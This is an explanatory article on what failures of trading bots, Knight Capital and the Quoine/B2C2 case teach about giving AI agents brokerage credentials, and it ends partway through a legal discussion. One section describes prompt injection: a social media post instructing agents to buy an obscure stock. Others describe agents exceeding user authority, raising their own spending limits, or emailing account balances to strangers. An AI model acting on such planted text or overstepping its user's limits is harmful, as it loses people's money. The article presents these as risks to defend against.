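# What failures of consumer trading bots teach about giving AI agents money and credentials

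## How bots and AI agents get access to a person's money

A trading bot is a program that places orders in a financial market by following fixed rules set by its user or vendor. Small investors have used them for more than a decade, many on cryptocurrency exchanges, where connecting a bot takes little more than an account. AI agents are newer. They use a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to choose and carry out actions, such as orders or payments, from instructions in ordinary language. On May 27, the large US retail broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to their accounts to trade stocks and make credit card purchases.

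Trading bots and AI agents both need their user to give them authority over an account. The amount and form of that authority determine how much the program can lose or give away when something goes wrong.

### One order, placed by a bot

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives customers a sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Suppose a user wants a bot to do this on a crypto exchange, with a coin instead.

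A bot cannot follow the sentence as written because "2% below" needs a reference price. Yesterday's closing price, the price 24 hours ago and the day's high are all reasonable choices, but they lead to different orders, so someone has to pick one and write it into the rule. The bot then runs the rule in a loop. Freqtrade, an open-source bot for crypto trading, repeats its loop every few seconds by default. Each time, it loads its record of open trades, fetches recent prices, tests the strategy's conditions for buying and selling, and updates the status of its orders.

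A rule that buys "every time" the price is down 2% also needs to check whether it has already bought. Without that check, a bot that runs the rule every five seconds buys $100 worth each time, or $1,200 a minute, for as long as the price stays down.

When the condition holds, the bot sends an order to the exchange and must prove that it has permission to trade on the account. It does this with an API key, a credential that lets a program act on an account without the user logging in. (An API is the interface that a service provides for other programs.) The key has a public part and a secret part (Paganini, 2021, *How cybercriminals abuse API keys to steal millions*). The bot signs each request with the secret part. The exchange accepts a valid signature as proof of permission, but cannot tell whether the user, the bot or a thief produced it.

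The order then reaches the order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell. Coinbase's *Exchange Matching Engine* describes the usual procedure. The best-priced offer trades first, the earlier of two equally priced offers takes priority, and the trade happens at the price of the offer that was already on the book. Suppose the coin has dropped from $50 at the start of the day to $49, with one coin on offer at $49.00 and five more at $49.50. The bot's $100 order buys the single coin at $49.00 and spends the remaining $51 at $49.50, so the user gets about 2.03 coins at an average of $49.25, before fees. The exchange marks the order as done, and the bot records the purchase on its next pass.

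### Market orders and stop-loss orders

The bot in this example used a market order, which buys or sells immediately at whatever price is available. For $100, the difference between $49.00 and $49.25 hardly matters. Such differences matter much more for a large order, or when few people are offering to trade, because the order keeps moving to worse offers until it is complete. A limit order instead sets the worst price the user will accept. *Understanding Order Types*, a staff bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that a market order generally executes immediately but at no guaranteed price, while a limit order guarantees the price but may never execute.

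Many users also set a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, called the stop price. The stop price only triggers the sale, though people tend to think of it as the price they will get. When the price reaches it, the order becomes a market order, and the SEC staff warn that the sale can take place far from the stop price. A brief dip is enough to trigger the order, even if the price recovers a minute later. A stop-limit order adds a minimum sale price. With a stop at $3.00 and a limit at $2.50, the shares go on sale when the price reaches $3.00 but cannot sell for less than $2.50. If the price drops straight past $2.50, the user still owns them.

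### What a key may do

When a user creates an API key on an exchange, they choose what the key can do. The usual permissions are reading the account (balances, orders, history), trading, and withdrawing money. Coinbase calls these view, trade and transfer, and has another for creating addresses that receive payments. A trade-only key, the natural choice for a bot, can place orders but cannot withdraw funds.

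Exchanges encourage users to limit what each API key can do. At Binance, a large crypto exchange, a new key is read-only until the user changes its permissions, according to Binance's *Quick Start*. To allow withdrawals, the user must first list the internet addresses from which the key will work (Binance, 2018, last updated March 2025). By default, Binance's system-generated keys also cannot trade without such a list, although users can switch that protection off. Kraken, a competitor, advises customers to make a separate key for each purpose and to withhold withdrawal permission from any key that only places orders.

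A thief who steals a read-only key can see the user's finances, and one who steals a key with withdrawal rights can empty the account. Thieves have also found ways to drain accounts with trade-only keys, even though those keys don't permit withdrawals.

### Borrowing and forced liquidation

Some accounts let the user, and therefore the user's bot, trade with borrowed money. At a stockbroker, this is called a margin account, and the holdings secure the loan. The broker requires the customer's equity, which is the value of the holdings minus the loan, to be at least a set fraction of the holdings' value. If the loan is *L* and the required fraction is *m*, the holdings must be worth at least *L* / (1 − *m*).

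In an example from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts, a customer buys $16,000 of securities, $8,000 of it with a loan, and their value drops to $12,000. The customer's equity is now $4,000. That is enough if the broker requires equity of 25% of the securities' value ($3,000), but $800 short if the broker requires 40% ($4,800). By the same arithmetic, the customer reaches the 25% limit when the securities have lost a third of their value, at about $10,667, and the 40% limit when they have lost only a sixth, at about $13,333.

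An account that falls below the limit faces forced liquidation, the automatic sale of a borrower's holdings when they no longer cover the loan. US brokers may give the customer time to add money, but they don't have to. FINRA's *Margin Disclosure Statement*, which the brokerage industry's self-regulator requires firms to give retail customers, states that the firm can sell without contacting the customer, choose what to sell, and raise its requirement without advance written notice. The customer owes whatever the sale doesn't cover. In another SEC example, someone buys a $50 stock with $25 of borrowed money and the price falls to $15. The customer loses the whole $25 stake and owes another $10 plus interest.

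A bot that buys every time the price falls is risky to run with borrowed money, because each fall reduces the account's equity and also triggers another purchase. The bot therefore adds to its position as the account gets closer to a forced sale.

### Brokers, exchanges and wallets

Where the money is held matters as much as what the key allows. A regulated stockbroker such as Robinhood's US brokerage is registered with the SEC and FINRA and belongs to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation. If a member firm fails, the corporation restores customers' missing cash and securities, within limits. It does not cover losses from bad trades, whether a person or a bot placed them.

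A crypto exchange typically holds its customers' coins for them by holding the private keys, the secret codes that authorize transactions. According to the SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, customers may lose access to their assets if the company holding the keys goes bankrupt, shuts down or is hacked. Regulation and insurance vary, and the SEC advises investors to look into both before choosing a company.

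The last option, which some bots use, is to trade directly from a wallet whose private key the user keeps. The bot must hold that key or have some way to sign with it, which gives it much more power than an API key would. An ordinary private key has no trade-only setting, and its owner cannot change or replace it, as the SEC staff point out. Anyone with a copy can send the coins away, and the owner can prevent this only by moving them to a new wallet first. Any limit therefore has to come from software built around the key. Coinbase offers a wallet of this sort for AI agents, which has spending limits and keeps the raw key out of the text that the model reads.

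### The same order, given to an AI agent

Now suppose the user gives an AI agent the sentence about the 2% fall and names a stock. The agent reaches the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026).

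In MCP, the application that the user talks to is called the host, and the service it connects to runs a server. The server offers tools, which are named functions that the model can call. A Robinhood customer adds the address of the broker's server to an application such as ChatGPT or Claude, logs in to Robinhood to approve the connection, and opens a dedicated, separately funded account. The agent is allowed to trade only from that account, but it can see the account numbers, balances and transaction histories of all the customer's accounts.

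The list of tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* suggests how the order would go. The model receives the user's sentence and descriptions of the tools. It calls `get_equity_quotes` to get the current price and the previous close, then compares the two. It may check how much cash is available, and it may call `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns any warnings. Then it calls `place_equity_order`, and the broker sends the order to the market.

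The agent still has to decide what "2% below" is measured against. It will probably use the previous close because the tool supplies that figure, but the user never specified it and may never learn that there was a choice. A language model also doesn't watch the market between requests, so something else has to prompt it to check, perhaps a timer in the application. The agent might instead write a small script to do the checking, in which case the user again has a trading bot, this time written by an AI.

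An agent may be able to place an order without asking the user first. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the host application to get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The July 2026 version lets a server reply to a tool call with a request for confirmation, which the application must answer before the call can go through. At Robinhood, whether the agent asks the user to confirm an action depends on what the user has told it, and it will trade without asking if the user has told it to act without approval.

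Robinhood first let agents trade stocks, soon added options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price later), and by July was planning to add crypto, The Information reported. For payments, Robinhood gives the agent its own virtual card number, with a spending limit that the customer sets.

### Why an agent is harder to predict

A bot with a fixed rule sends the same order whenever it has the same prices and record of past trades, so its owner can run it on last year's prices and see which orders it would have sent. This test can reveal a bad rule, such as one that buys every five seconds. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so an agent that uses one can respond to the same request with different actions. Turning off the randomness helps only partly, because a small change in the wording of the request, or in a news story the agent reads, can still change what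 it does. A successful trial of an agent is therefore weaker evidence about the next run than a successful trial of a bot.

A simple trading bot takes in numbers, so someone can fool it by moving the price but not by writing something on a web page. An AI agent takes in text, and Robinhood encourages customers to have their agents look through news and "social sentiment" for investment ideas. Strangers write that text, which exposes the agent to prompt injection, where someone places text where an AI agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a social media post could tell any agent reading it to buy a certain obscure stock immediately. The model receives the user's request and the post in one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. Tools can carry the same risk, and the Model Context Protocol specification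 says to treat a tool's description of itself as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

An agent may also be connected to email, files, a browser or a payment card. Kraken's advice to give each program its own narrow key works because each program does one job. An agent that does five jobs holds five sets of permissions and can use them together. Read access to a customer's brokerage accounts is fairly harmless on its own, and so is the ability to send email. But an agent with both could email the customer's balances to a stranger, and the instruction to do so could arrive in an email.

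### What the evidence can tell us

The evidence about failures comes from several kinds of sources. Regulators have investigated trading firms and obtained their internal records, and a court has ruled on disputed automated trades. Exchanges and victims have described thefts. Price data show how markets behaved during crashes, and account data show how customers of automated strategies fared. The evidence on AI agents consists of incident reports and experiments, most of them recent. An official investigation can establish the order of events almost to the second, but regulators investigate disasters at large firms, so the only record of a small loss may be a post giving the victim's account.

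Nearly all of this material is skewed toward failures, because nobody files a report when a bot runs without trouble for a year. Suppose a list contains 20 cases in which an agent lost its user's money. That is one user in 50 if 1,000 people were using such agents, but one in 50,000 if a million were. The list doesn't include the number of users, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of loss. The count of 20 is also unreliable, because some victims keep quiet and some reported losses are fraud. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, has brought cases against sellers of supposedly AI-driven investments, one of which cost customers nearly 30,000 bitcoins.

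An incident list can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, which is often what someone designing a safeguard needs to know, but it can't show how likely the failure is. Account data and experiments are better for estimating likelihood because they cover all the accounts or runs, including the uneventful ones. Almost no such data exists for AI agents at retail brokers. In July 2026, when Robinhood's service was about two months old, The Information wrote that it was probably too early even for the firms involved to judge how well the agents were trading.

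## The official investigation of Knight Capital's $460 million loss

A bot that buys whenever a price is down, without checking whether it has already bought, keeps buying until something else stops it. On August 1, 2012, a much larger program with a similar fault ran for 45 minutes at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes the failure step by step.

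### Old code on one server

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. The router often split orders, so a customer's order for 1,000 shares (the "parent") might go out as ten orders for 100 shares each (the "children"). A router that does this has to count the shares it has already traded so that it stops sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

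The router's Power Peg function originally had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the router could still run it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterward. From then on, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

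In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function the router ran. Setting the flag to "yes" would run the new retail function on a server with the new code, but would still run Power Peg on a server with the old code.

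Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

When the flagged orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router. The router turned 212 retail orders into over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

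Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and now had to buy them back. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman write in *Preventing Crashes* that Knight took the loss when it sold the unwanted shares, and they put the loss at $10 million for each minute the fault had lasted.

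### Safeguards that did not stop the orders

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

Knight also had a price check that required an order's price to be within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The check did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. It probably wouldn't have helped much if it had applied, because a price check can catch an order at an absurd price, but the problem was thousands of repeated orders, many of them at ordinary prices.

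The $2 million limit that Knight had set on positions in its 33 Account was more relevant. The account held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer's order. Power Peg's surplus trades were of this kind, and they accumulated there. Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so the account's positions could pass $2 million, and then $2 billion, without the router rejecting any orders.

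Knight relied on people watching a screen to enforce the limit. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account at the opening. The monitoring program displayed the positions but not the limits, which staff had to remember. It sent no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff also could not quickly tell where the large positions were coming from.

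Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit a profit-and-loss limit, but the router had no similar control. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* highlights failings for other brokers to note, including Knight's reliance on human monitoring and its lack of any control to halt a system behaving abnormally.

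Knight could have discovered the gap after an earlier accident. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk left test data in place after a weekend drill, and its software used that data to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then fixed the system that had failed and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send out bad orders. When the SEC (2013) announced the Knight settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

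### The repair that made things worse

Knight had no written procedure for an incident like this, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it.

The SEC found that removing the new code made the problem worse. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg on servers without the new code, so servers that had been working properly began sending runaway orders too. The removal would have been a sensible repair if the new code had been faulty. The SEC did not say when it happened, so there is no way to work out how much of the $460 million it added.

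It is easy to judge Knight's staff too harshly for going back to the last working version of the software. The engineer John Allspaw points out in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) that this is an ordinary response when new software malfunctions. The staff had a reasonable theory, but testing it on a live system was expensive.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders whichever theory was right. A control that stops one program or account from sending further orders is called a kill switch, while a circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone in a market. Someone must also know when to use a kill switch and have the authority to do so. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

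### How far to trust the order

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings, so the SEC's account was never tested at trial. Allspaw's larger complaint is that the order isn't an accident investigation. The SEC's job was to compare what Knight did with what the rules required, and it didn't need to find out why people acted as they did. The order therefore leaves open questions that matter for preventing another accident, such as why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code, and whether staff had seen e-mails like the 97 before and those had turned out to be harmless.

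The complaint applies most strongly to the SEC's statements about what might have averted the loss. According to the order, a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Perhaps it could have, but second checkers miss things too. A reader of the Kitchen Soap post replied that this was beside the point, because an order router needs an independent gateway that limits the damage however careful the programmers are. The reader seems right. Even if we are unsure why the technician missed a server, we can be fairly sure that a working limit would have stopped the orders, because that conclusion depends on arithmetic and hardly at all on guesses about people.

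The SEC's order is much weaker evidence about consumers. The $460 million was Knight's loss, and the SEC did not report that the customers behind the 212 orders lost anything. Other traders got worse or better prices than they would have otherwise. Someone running a bot at home doesn't have eight servers to keep in sync and can't run up billions of dollars in positions. One firm's case also can't show how often retail bots get stuck in a loop.

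### How much a limit would have saved

Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. They grew over 45 minutes, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have reached Knight's $2 million limit, which Knight did not enforce, in about 0.8 seconds.

Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At the same percentage, $2 million of such positions would have cost it about $140,000. The loss would probably have been smaller, because trades on that scale would have moved prices much less.

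To work, a limit has to be checked before each order is sent. This kind of check, called a pre-trade limit, rejects any order that would break the limit. The check also has to count orders still waiting to trade, which Knight's position limits did not. If a limit counted only completed trades, and reports of those trades arrived ten seconds late, a firm trading at Knight's average rate would be about $25 million over the limit before the first rejection. A person monitoring the trades would be slower still, and each minute spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do would have added almost $150 million to Knight's positions.

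The same reasoning gives a bound for any program that acts with someone's money. Let *F* be the funds within the program's reach, *r* the most it can lose per second, and *t* the number of seconds from the start of the fault until the losses stop. The program can't lose more than it can reach, so the loss is at most *F*. It also can't lose money faster than *r*, so the loss is at most *r* × *t*. Both statements hold at once, which gives:

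loss ≤ min(*F*, *r* × *t*)

*F* includes whatever the program can borrow. Short selling has no fixed *F*, because the price of the shares the seller must buy back can rise without limit. If the program leaves the user with assets that are still falling in price, *t* continues after the program stops sending orders. For cash purchases, the simplest fix is to set *r* to the rate of spending, which assumes that everything bought becomes worthless.

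If the bot spends $1,200 a minute while its owner sleeps for eight hours, *r* × *t* is $576,000. If the account holds $5,000 and the bot can't borrow, *F* is smaller, and the bot will spend everything in a little over four minutes. A kill switch that the owner has to press is no use while the owner is asleep. Keeping less money in the account or capping daily purchases would help.

Now suppose an AI agent, also starting with $5,000, wastes $20 a day on things its user didn't want. The money would last 250 days. A user who reads the statement every 30 days and then disconnects the agent loses at most $600, so checking more often helps a lot in this case.

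### What the Market Access Rule requires

When Knight's router failed, US brokers were already required to block such orders under the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue that isn't a registered exchange), including those that give customers direct access. Knight was the first firm the SEC enforced the rule against.

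The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be designed to reject orders that look like duplicates and orders that fall outside appropriate price or size limits, individually or over a short period. If Knight had applied these checks to the orders leaving its router, those orders would have failed several of them almost immediately.

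The rule also requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control." The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that only the broker providing the access may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may use someone else's software for the checks, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer. Without these restrictions, a customer could raise its own limit.

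Brokers set the dollar limits themselves, based on things like the customer's finances and usual trading, and must be able to justify their choice. Allspaw thinks this leaves the rule vague, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about the appropriate limit. The rule also requires the broker to review its controls every year and the chief executive to certify them. Knight had done a review and concluded that it complied, but the review had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive signed the certification in March 2012, less than five months before the loss.

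The SEC staff apply the rule to every order, whether a person types it or a computer generates it. An AI agent's order for shares therefore has to pass the same kind of checks before it reaches a US exchange. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still has a chapter on the rule.

But the rule exists to protect brokers and markets, and it protects customers less. A customer whose agent wastes $5,000 of the customer's own cash hasn't exceeded any credit limit. Some brokers reach the exchange only through a second broker, which sets its credit limit for the first broker as a whole and may rely on the first broker's assurances about individual customers. One person's mistake could be far too small to trigger that limit. The rule doesn't cover futures, card payments, or trades in crypto coins that aren't securities.

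### Limits, comparisons and a stop procedure for an agent

Power Peg's counter was part of the router, so a change to the router could disable it. If a user instructs an AI agent never to spend more than $500, that limit has the same weakness, because it holds only as long as the model follows the instruction. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post on AI agents at brokerage firms, Ruppert lists the risk that an agent may act beyond what its user authorized or intended.

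A limit at the broker or card company keeps working when the model makes a mistake, because the company's software rejects the order. A dedicated account does much the same by making *F* small. In either case, the agent must not be able to change the limit. An agent with access to a browser where its user is logged in to the broker might be able to raise its limit or move more money into its account. The Market Access Rule avoids this problem by giving the broker exclusive control over the limits.

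The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A router can do this simply by adding up the shares in the child orders, both traded and still waiting, and rejecting any new child order that would take the total above the size of the parent order.

Checking an agent's orders against its instructions is harder because an instruction in ordinary language often contains no number to compare with. "Buy $100 of this stock each time it falls 2% in a day" can be turned into fixed terms: one named stock, purchases only, $100 per order, and at most one order a day (if that is what the user meant). An ordinary program can check each order against those terms. "Put some money into promising energy companies" gives the program almost nothing to check, so the user would first have to agree to a list of stocks, a total and an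 end date. It makes sense to keep the language model out of the checking, since a model that misread the instruction could misread it again.

Comparing the request with the result also requires a record of both. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), FINRA told firms considering AI agents in its 2026 report to log the agents' actions and decisions and to put guardrails on what they can do. A log by itself only allows monitoring after the fact, and Knight had plenty of information about what its router was doing, so the comparison also has to be able to block the order.

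A person could instead approve every order. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) doubts that human oversight of every agent action will be realistic, and raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches or circuit breakers for faulty AI models. People can also dismiss warnings they should heed, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 by clicking through pop-up alerts on a mistaken order.

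FINRA's suggestions have since become stricter. Its 2027 report, as described in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), suggests that firms make clear who has the authority to shut an agent down and give agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. This advice is for brokerage firms, but a retail customer who connects an agent in order to trade has already given it access to a trading system.

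Such a customer can still decide in advance how to stop the agent. The customer should be able to cut off its access at the broker, by disconnecting it or deleting its API key, because a typed command works only if the agent obeys it. Knight's experience suggests cutting off access before investigating what went wrong. Asking a malfunctioning agent to undo its own trades is risky for the same reason Knight's repair was. The agent may be wrong about what it has bought, and then sell too much or buy again.

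After that, the user has to cancel any open orders, since an order already at the broker can trade after the agent loses access. The user also has to decide what to do with whatever the agent bought. Selling it all immediately with market orders may get poor prices, particularly if the agent's own buying had pushed the market up.

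## A court case on trades at 250 times the market price

In April 2017, software on Quoine, a Singapore crypto exchange, traded overnight at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine cancelled the trades, which would be the simplest remedy when a program trades badly, and B2C2, the trading company that stood to profit, sued. Knight settled with the SEC, but this dispute went to trial and then to appeal, so each side could challenge the other's account of the facts. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges on the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades.

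### From a password change to a price of 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Its chief technology officer, Mario Lozada, estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the market making. A pricing program fetched prices from four other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's offers.

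On April 13, Quoine changed the passwords of several critical systems for security reasons but forgot to update the pricing program. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether against bitcoin. Someone had switched off the error messages that would normally have reported this, and Quoine didn't notice for six days, while traders used up the offers left in the order book.

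Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly checked whether their holdings covered the loans, based on the simulated cost of buying the ether back from the offers on Quoine's own order book. As the book emptied, that cost rose, although the price of ether elsewhere had done nothing unusual. Late on April 19, the software calculated that neither customer had enough cover and began forced liquidation, using their bitcoin to buy ether with market orders.

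According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Pulsar's purchases began at 11:31 p.m. at about 0.0395 bitcoin per ether. The price rose to 0.0423 as they used up Quoine's last offers. The next offers, from other traders, ranged from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m., B2C2's software offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. These were now the cheapest offers on the exchange, and a market order has no price limit, so the purchases went through.

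In the disputed trades, B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the usual rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the same ether would have cost about 12.4 bitcoin, so the borrowers overpaid by about 3,080 bitcoin. At the rough values B2C2's software used internally, $50 for an ether and $1,200 for a bitcoin, B2C2 gave up about $15,500 and received about $3.7 million. Pulsar's account held only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange deducted more than 3,000 and left the balance negative. Lozada saw the trades the next day and cancelled them.

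### Why B2C2's software had a fallback price

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of its trading software. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange, ignoring very small ones, so it could not calculate prices this way when the order book was empty.

Boonen chose not to make the software stop when this happened. The later steps of the program needed both a buying price and a selling price from the first step, so a gap on either side would have halted everything. He had designed the software to run unattended day and night, and B2C2 was using it on 15 exchanges. Only the two founders watched it, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. He therefore had the program add invented prices to its own copy of the order book, so that it always had something to calculate from. The invented price was 10 bitcoin for sales of ether and 0.00001 bitcoin for purchases.

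Boonen chose the fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether deliberately. His first fallback price was close to infinity, and his second, which applied to every pair of currencies, was about 50 bitcoin per ether. In June 2016, he gave each pair its own figure. He wanted a price so favorable that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted, but not so extreme that an exchange would reject the order. The fallback protected B2C2, as intended, at the expense of whoever traded against it.

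The software also limited the size of each order, which it calculated by multiplying the amount of ether for sale by $50, regardless of the price B2C2 was asking. The limit therefore restricted how much ether B2C2 could give up but not how much it might receive in return. Boonen explained that he considered ether the riskier currency and wanted to avoid selling too much of it by accident.

Anyone who runs a bot has to make a similar choice about missing data, often without realizing it. If the price service fails for the bot that buys whenever a price is down 2%, and the bot records the missing price as zero, it calculates a 100% fall and buys. If it reuses the last price it received, it won't buy, but any rule for selling in a crash won't work either. Stopping and alerting the owner is usually safer for a bot that trades only with cash. If the bot trades with borrowed money, stopping can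 leave the owner with a loan that nobody is managing.

An AI agent might replace a missing price with one that nobody chose. If the broker's price tool returns an error, the model may use a week-old price from a web page, and the resulting order will look normal. A user can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program block any order whose price didn't come from the broker within, say, the last minute.

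### Where the chain could have broken

The most direct safeguard would have been a price band, which blocks trades outside a set range around a reference price. With a band of 20% on either side of 0.04, Quoine would have allowed trades only between 0.032 and 0.048 bitcoin. That range included all of Quoine's own remaining offers and excluded the offers from 0.05 upward. Even if the borrowers had bought all 309.25 ether at 0.048, they would have paid about 14.8 bitcoin, only about 2.5 more than at the usual rate.

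The reference price for such a band is hard to choose. Quoine had just lost its outside prices, so a band that relied on the same program would have had no price to compare trades with. A band around the last trade on Quoine's own exchange would have moved with the prices it was supposed to check. A 20% band would have allowed a purchase at 0.05 after one at 0.0423, and the ceiling would then have risen to 0.06. With enough offers in between, the price could have gone from 0.04 to 10 in 31 steps of no more than 20% each. A band therefore needs a separate source of prices, and should refuse trades when that source fails.

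A user can set one side of a price band with a limit order. A bot or broker can also compare each order with a second price source before sending it. Neither would have protected Pulsar, because the exchange itself sent the orders as market orders. Borrowers can lower this risk only by borrowing less or keeping more collateral in the account.

A rule to stop when data are missing would have helped too, but its effect would have depended on which program stopped. Quoine's pricing program did stop, but the rest of the exchange kept running, including the part that valued loans from an order book that the pricing program no longer filled. If Quoine had paused forced liquidations until its outside prices came back, the disputed trades would not have happened, though Quoine, as the lender, could have lost money if ether really had been rising. If B2C2's software had stopped instead, B2C2 would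 not have made its sales, but other traders' software was also raising its prices and might have sold to the borrowers at 10 bitcoin or more.

The exchange also lacked a balance check, which Lozada admitted in cross-examination was poor design. With a check, the exchange would have spent only the 13.5 bitcoin in Pulsar's account. That would have bought 1.35 ether at 10 bitcoin each, compared with about 338 at the usual rate, so Pulsar would still have lost almost everything it had there. In the formula from the Knight case, a balance check caps the loss at *F*, the funds within reach, while a price band can keep it far below *F*.

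### How the trial tested the facts

Quoine argued that Boonen had set his fallback price to profit from other people's errors. Its expert, Vikram Kapoor, studied B2C2's code and suspected that changes made on April 13, the day of the password change, had caused the software to place orders more often. B2C2's expert concluded from the data that the software had run every five milliseconds both before and after that day. Under cross-examination, Kapoor conceded that he could not be certain. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, accepted Boonen's evidence that he knew nothing of the fault until after the trades.

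Thorley also noted that the facts presented had changed somewhat since an earlier hearing, partly because Lozada had not investigated the incident thoroughly enough before giving his first account. An exchange's blog post about its own failure doesn't usually get this kind of correction.

But the court considered only the questions that the parties brought to it. Kapoor's opinion was that the forced liquidations would not have happened if Quoine's pricing program had been working, but Thorley excluded it because the parties had not agreed to expert evidence on that point. The trial also did not establish why other traders' software had raised its prices as far as 1 bitcoin.

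Like the Knight case, this one can't show how common such failures are, and small losses rarely reach a court. Boonen told the court he was there because the sum was big enough. By the trial ruling, B2C2 was seeking 3,085 bitcoin, worth about $14 million according to Asian Legal Business.

### Why Quoine could not cancel

Quoine told users in its terms that once it had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible." Four weeks before the trades, it posted a separate risk statement on its website, saying it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value." Both courts held that this statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling users that the terms had changed. Thorley thought the clause would have been clear enough to enforce if it had been part of the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought it still would not have covered these trades,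 because each program had placed exactly the orders its designers had set it to place.

Some exchanges can still cancel automated trades. Quoine's witnesses pointed to stock exchanges, and to crypto exchanges including Coinbase and Kraken, that could cancel clearly erroneous trades. Thorley ruled the evidence irrelevant because those exchanges had written the power into their terms and Quoine had not. Exchanges have also chosen to reimburse customers, as Coinbase did after a crash in 2017, or to reverse trades, as Binance did in 2018. Users have to read an exchange's terms to know whether it can cancel erroneous trades, including ones that they profited from.

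B2C2 lost one argument on appeal, that Quoine held its bitcoin in trust. The appeal judges found that a customer's balance was a debt Quoine owed, much like a bank deposit. B2C2 still had a right to the proceeds under its contract. Thorley had already declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much, and had left the amount of damages to be decided later.

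### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defense was that the trades were invalid because the borrowers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a buyer who knows a price is a mistake cannot hold the seller to it. In an earlier case, a retailer accidentally listed a $3,854 laser printer at $66, and 784 people ordered 4,086 printers before anyone corrected the price. The buyers who sued for their printers lost because they had known the price was wrong. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party didn't know of the mistake but should have, provided that party behaved unconscionably.

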